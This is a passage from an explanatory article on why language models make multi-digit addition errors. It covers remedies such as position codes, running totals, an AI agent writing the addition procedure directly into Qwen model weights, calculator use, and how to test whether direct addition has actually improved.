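After a day of training on one graphics processor, these networks got 92.9% of sums right on numbers of 21 to 100 digits. Feeding the question into the network again at later layers and running the same layers more than once raised this to 99.1%. Accuracy was still at least 95% at 120 digits, about as far as the codes reach. A network trained on both addition and subtraction also handled longer numbers in both.

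A user can't add such codes to a finished commercial model. The codes require single-digit tokens and reversed numbers, and McLeish and colleagues did not test them on a model that also handles ordinary language. Commas that group the digits from the right are a much simpler aid for existing models with three-digit tokens.

*Rational Transductors* (2026) gives the transformer a small memory that holds the current carry and passes it from one column to the next. The model uses no position codes. The paper reports that a network trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits learned the carry rule exactly, in tests that went up to 1,000 digits.

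### Adding many numbers

Long lists cause larger carries and skipped or repeated numbers. Keeping a running total helps with both, because each step then adds only two numbers.

*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2025) combines running totals with position codes. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each padded to three digits and reversed, as 000, 750, 501 and 102. Every digit has one code for its column and another for its number's place in the list. The network needs only a fixed number of earlier tokens to write each digit, however long the list is.

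The networks were trained on two to ten numbers of up to ten digits and tested on up to 30 numbers of 30 digits. The best design, a small two-layer network, had a median accuracy of at least 90% at every size. The largest problems require 1,023 correct tokens in a row, so 90% accuracy corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 tokens. Networks that used the same running totals with other position codes failed completely at 13 numbers of 13 digits. Without the running totals, accuracy was close to zero beyond the training sizes.

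Cho and colleagues point out that their method works only for tasks whose structure is known in advance, because someone has to design the steps and the codes. The running total is the easiest part to use with existing models, since a user can prompt them to write one addition per line.

### Writing the procedure into the weights

The remedies so far change what a model writes or how it learns. In the November 2026 study *Don't Train It, Write It*, the AI agent Claude Code instead added its procedure to the two small Qwen models as new neurons and attention heads. The altered models answer directly, in the usual order, and their original weights are unchanged.

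The procedure resembles the labelling method for carries. In one version, the new parts first recognise the wording of the question and measure the length of the numbers. They then fetch the two digits in the current column, identify which columns to the right produce or pass on a carry, and raise the score of the correct next digit. This version uses 330 new neurons and 90 attention heads in six layers.

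For comparison, the study fine-tuned the original models on 25,600 practice sums of up to 12 digits, the longest the agent could run, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | 1 to 12 digits | 13 to 20 digits | 21 to 30 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | 81.5% | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 91.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
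| Either model, procedure written in | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fine-tuning rewards any calculation that gives the right answers on the training sums, and many such calculations fail at 13 digits. The agent already knew how addition works at every length, so it only had to discover how the model represents digits and their positions. The longer sums tested whether what it found still held.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) gives a similar explanation for networks that play simple games. Weights written from the rules did better on new levels than weights trained in the same network, because training used only example levels.

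The comparison isn't entirely even. The agent could ask for its accuracy at each length up to 30 digits, though it never saw the sums themselves. In one of the ten sessions, accuracy was 14% at 20 digits and 0% at 24, and the agent then revised its work. The fine-tuned models also had none of the aids that help trained networks handle longer numbers, such as reversed answers or aligned position codes, and better training methods exist, according to the study.

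According to the agent's reports, the written procedure can also fail at carrying when five to eight columns in a row, depending on the session, each add up to 9. A run of five occurs in only about one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, so the test of 3,000 sums per session could easily have contained none. The pair of 12-digit sums suggested earlier for testing long cascades has a run of eight and would be a much harder test.

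An addition session took a median of 2.2 hours. In the one altered model that the study checked in full, predictions on more than a million tokens of ordinary text did not change. But the procedure responds only to one fixed wording of the question, and further training might damage it. In the game-playing networks, a single standard training update removed most of the written network's success.

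### From error to remedy

The tests described earlier can show which kind of error a model makes. This table gives a remedy to try on a finished model and one for developers who can train it:

| Observed error | Without training | With training | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascades: a digit is off by 1 next to a column total of 9 or 10 | ask for one column per line, from the units | reversed answers or detailed steps | numbers longer than those in training |
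| Shifted numbers: the answer fits a sum with one number moved sideways | group the digits from the right with commas | aligned position codes | numbers beyond the range of the codes |
| Missing signs: the magnitude is right but has no minus sign | use the instruction-tuned version, or show examples with negative answers | a scratchpad that finds the sign in the last column | mistakes in the final conversion |
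| Too many numbers: accuracy falls as the list grows | ask for a running total after each number | running totals with codes for column and number | one wrong total spoils all the later ones |

If a model makes several kinds of error, it is best to correct alignment first, because a carry from the wrong column is useless. Training on extra examples of cascading carries is also worth trying, but it did not correct the errors of the one-layer network, which lacked the capacity to compute them.

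Correcting digits with probes, as Wen and colleagues did, requires access to the activations and is mainly a research tool.

### When to use a calculator

Anyone who only needs the right total should use a calculator or have the model run code. A program adds numbers of any practical length exactly, and for a long sum, a short script uses fewer tokens than a detailed scratchpad. The user should take the total from the program's output rather than the model's reply, because the model may not run the code or may copy the result incorrectly.

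A calculator can't correct a model that adds the wrong numbers. *Don't Train It, Write It* estimated that perfect addition and subtraction would raise Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on 400 word problems with large numbers only from 23.5% to 28.25%. Perfect arithmetic in all four operations would raise it to just 32%, so most of the failures must have had other causes. Written steps are the better choice when a reader needs to check the reasoning or no tool is available.

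Bie and colleagues accept that tools or special training can probably fix these errors, but they doubt that correcting weaknesses one at a time will lead to reliable general systems. This doubt is a good reason for researchers to keep studying direct addition, though it doesn't matter much to someone who just needs to add some numbers.

### Checking whether the direct method has changed

A higher score after one of these remedies doesn't show that the model now adds differently when it answers directly. Reversed answers and written steps replace one hard calculation with several easier ones, and a calculator does the addition instead of the model. The procedure that the agent wrote does produce direct answers, but only when the question uses the procedure's wording. If the question is worded differently, the model uses its original weights and will probably make the same errors as before.

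A correct answer after written steps doesn't prove that the model used those steps. Lee and colleagues replaced the digits, the carries or both in short scratchpads with random values, leaving only the final answers correct, and then trained networks on them. The networks needed more examples but eventually reached full accuracy, so they had learned another way to get the answer.

To find out whether the direct method has improved, a tester should give the model the same paired sums before and after the correction. The model should answer in the usual order, without working or tools, and some questions should use wordings that were not in the training. If the model gets more of the long cascades right after the correction, its direct method has improved, at least for numbers of that length.
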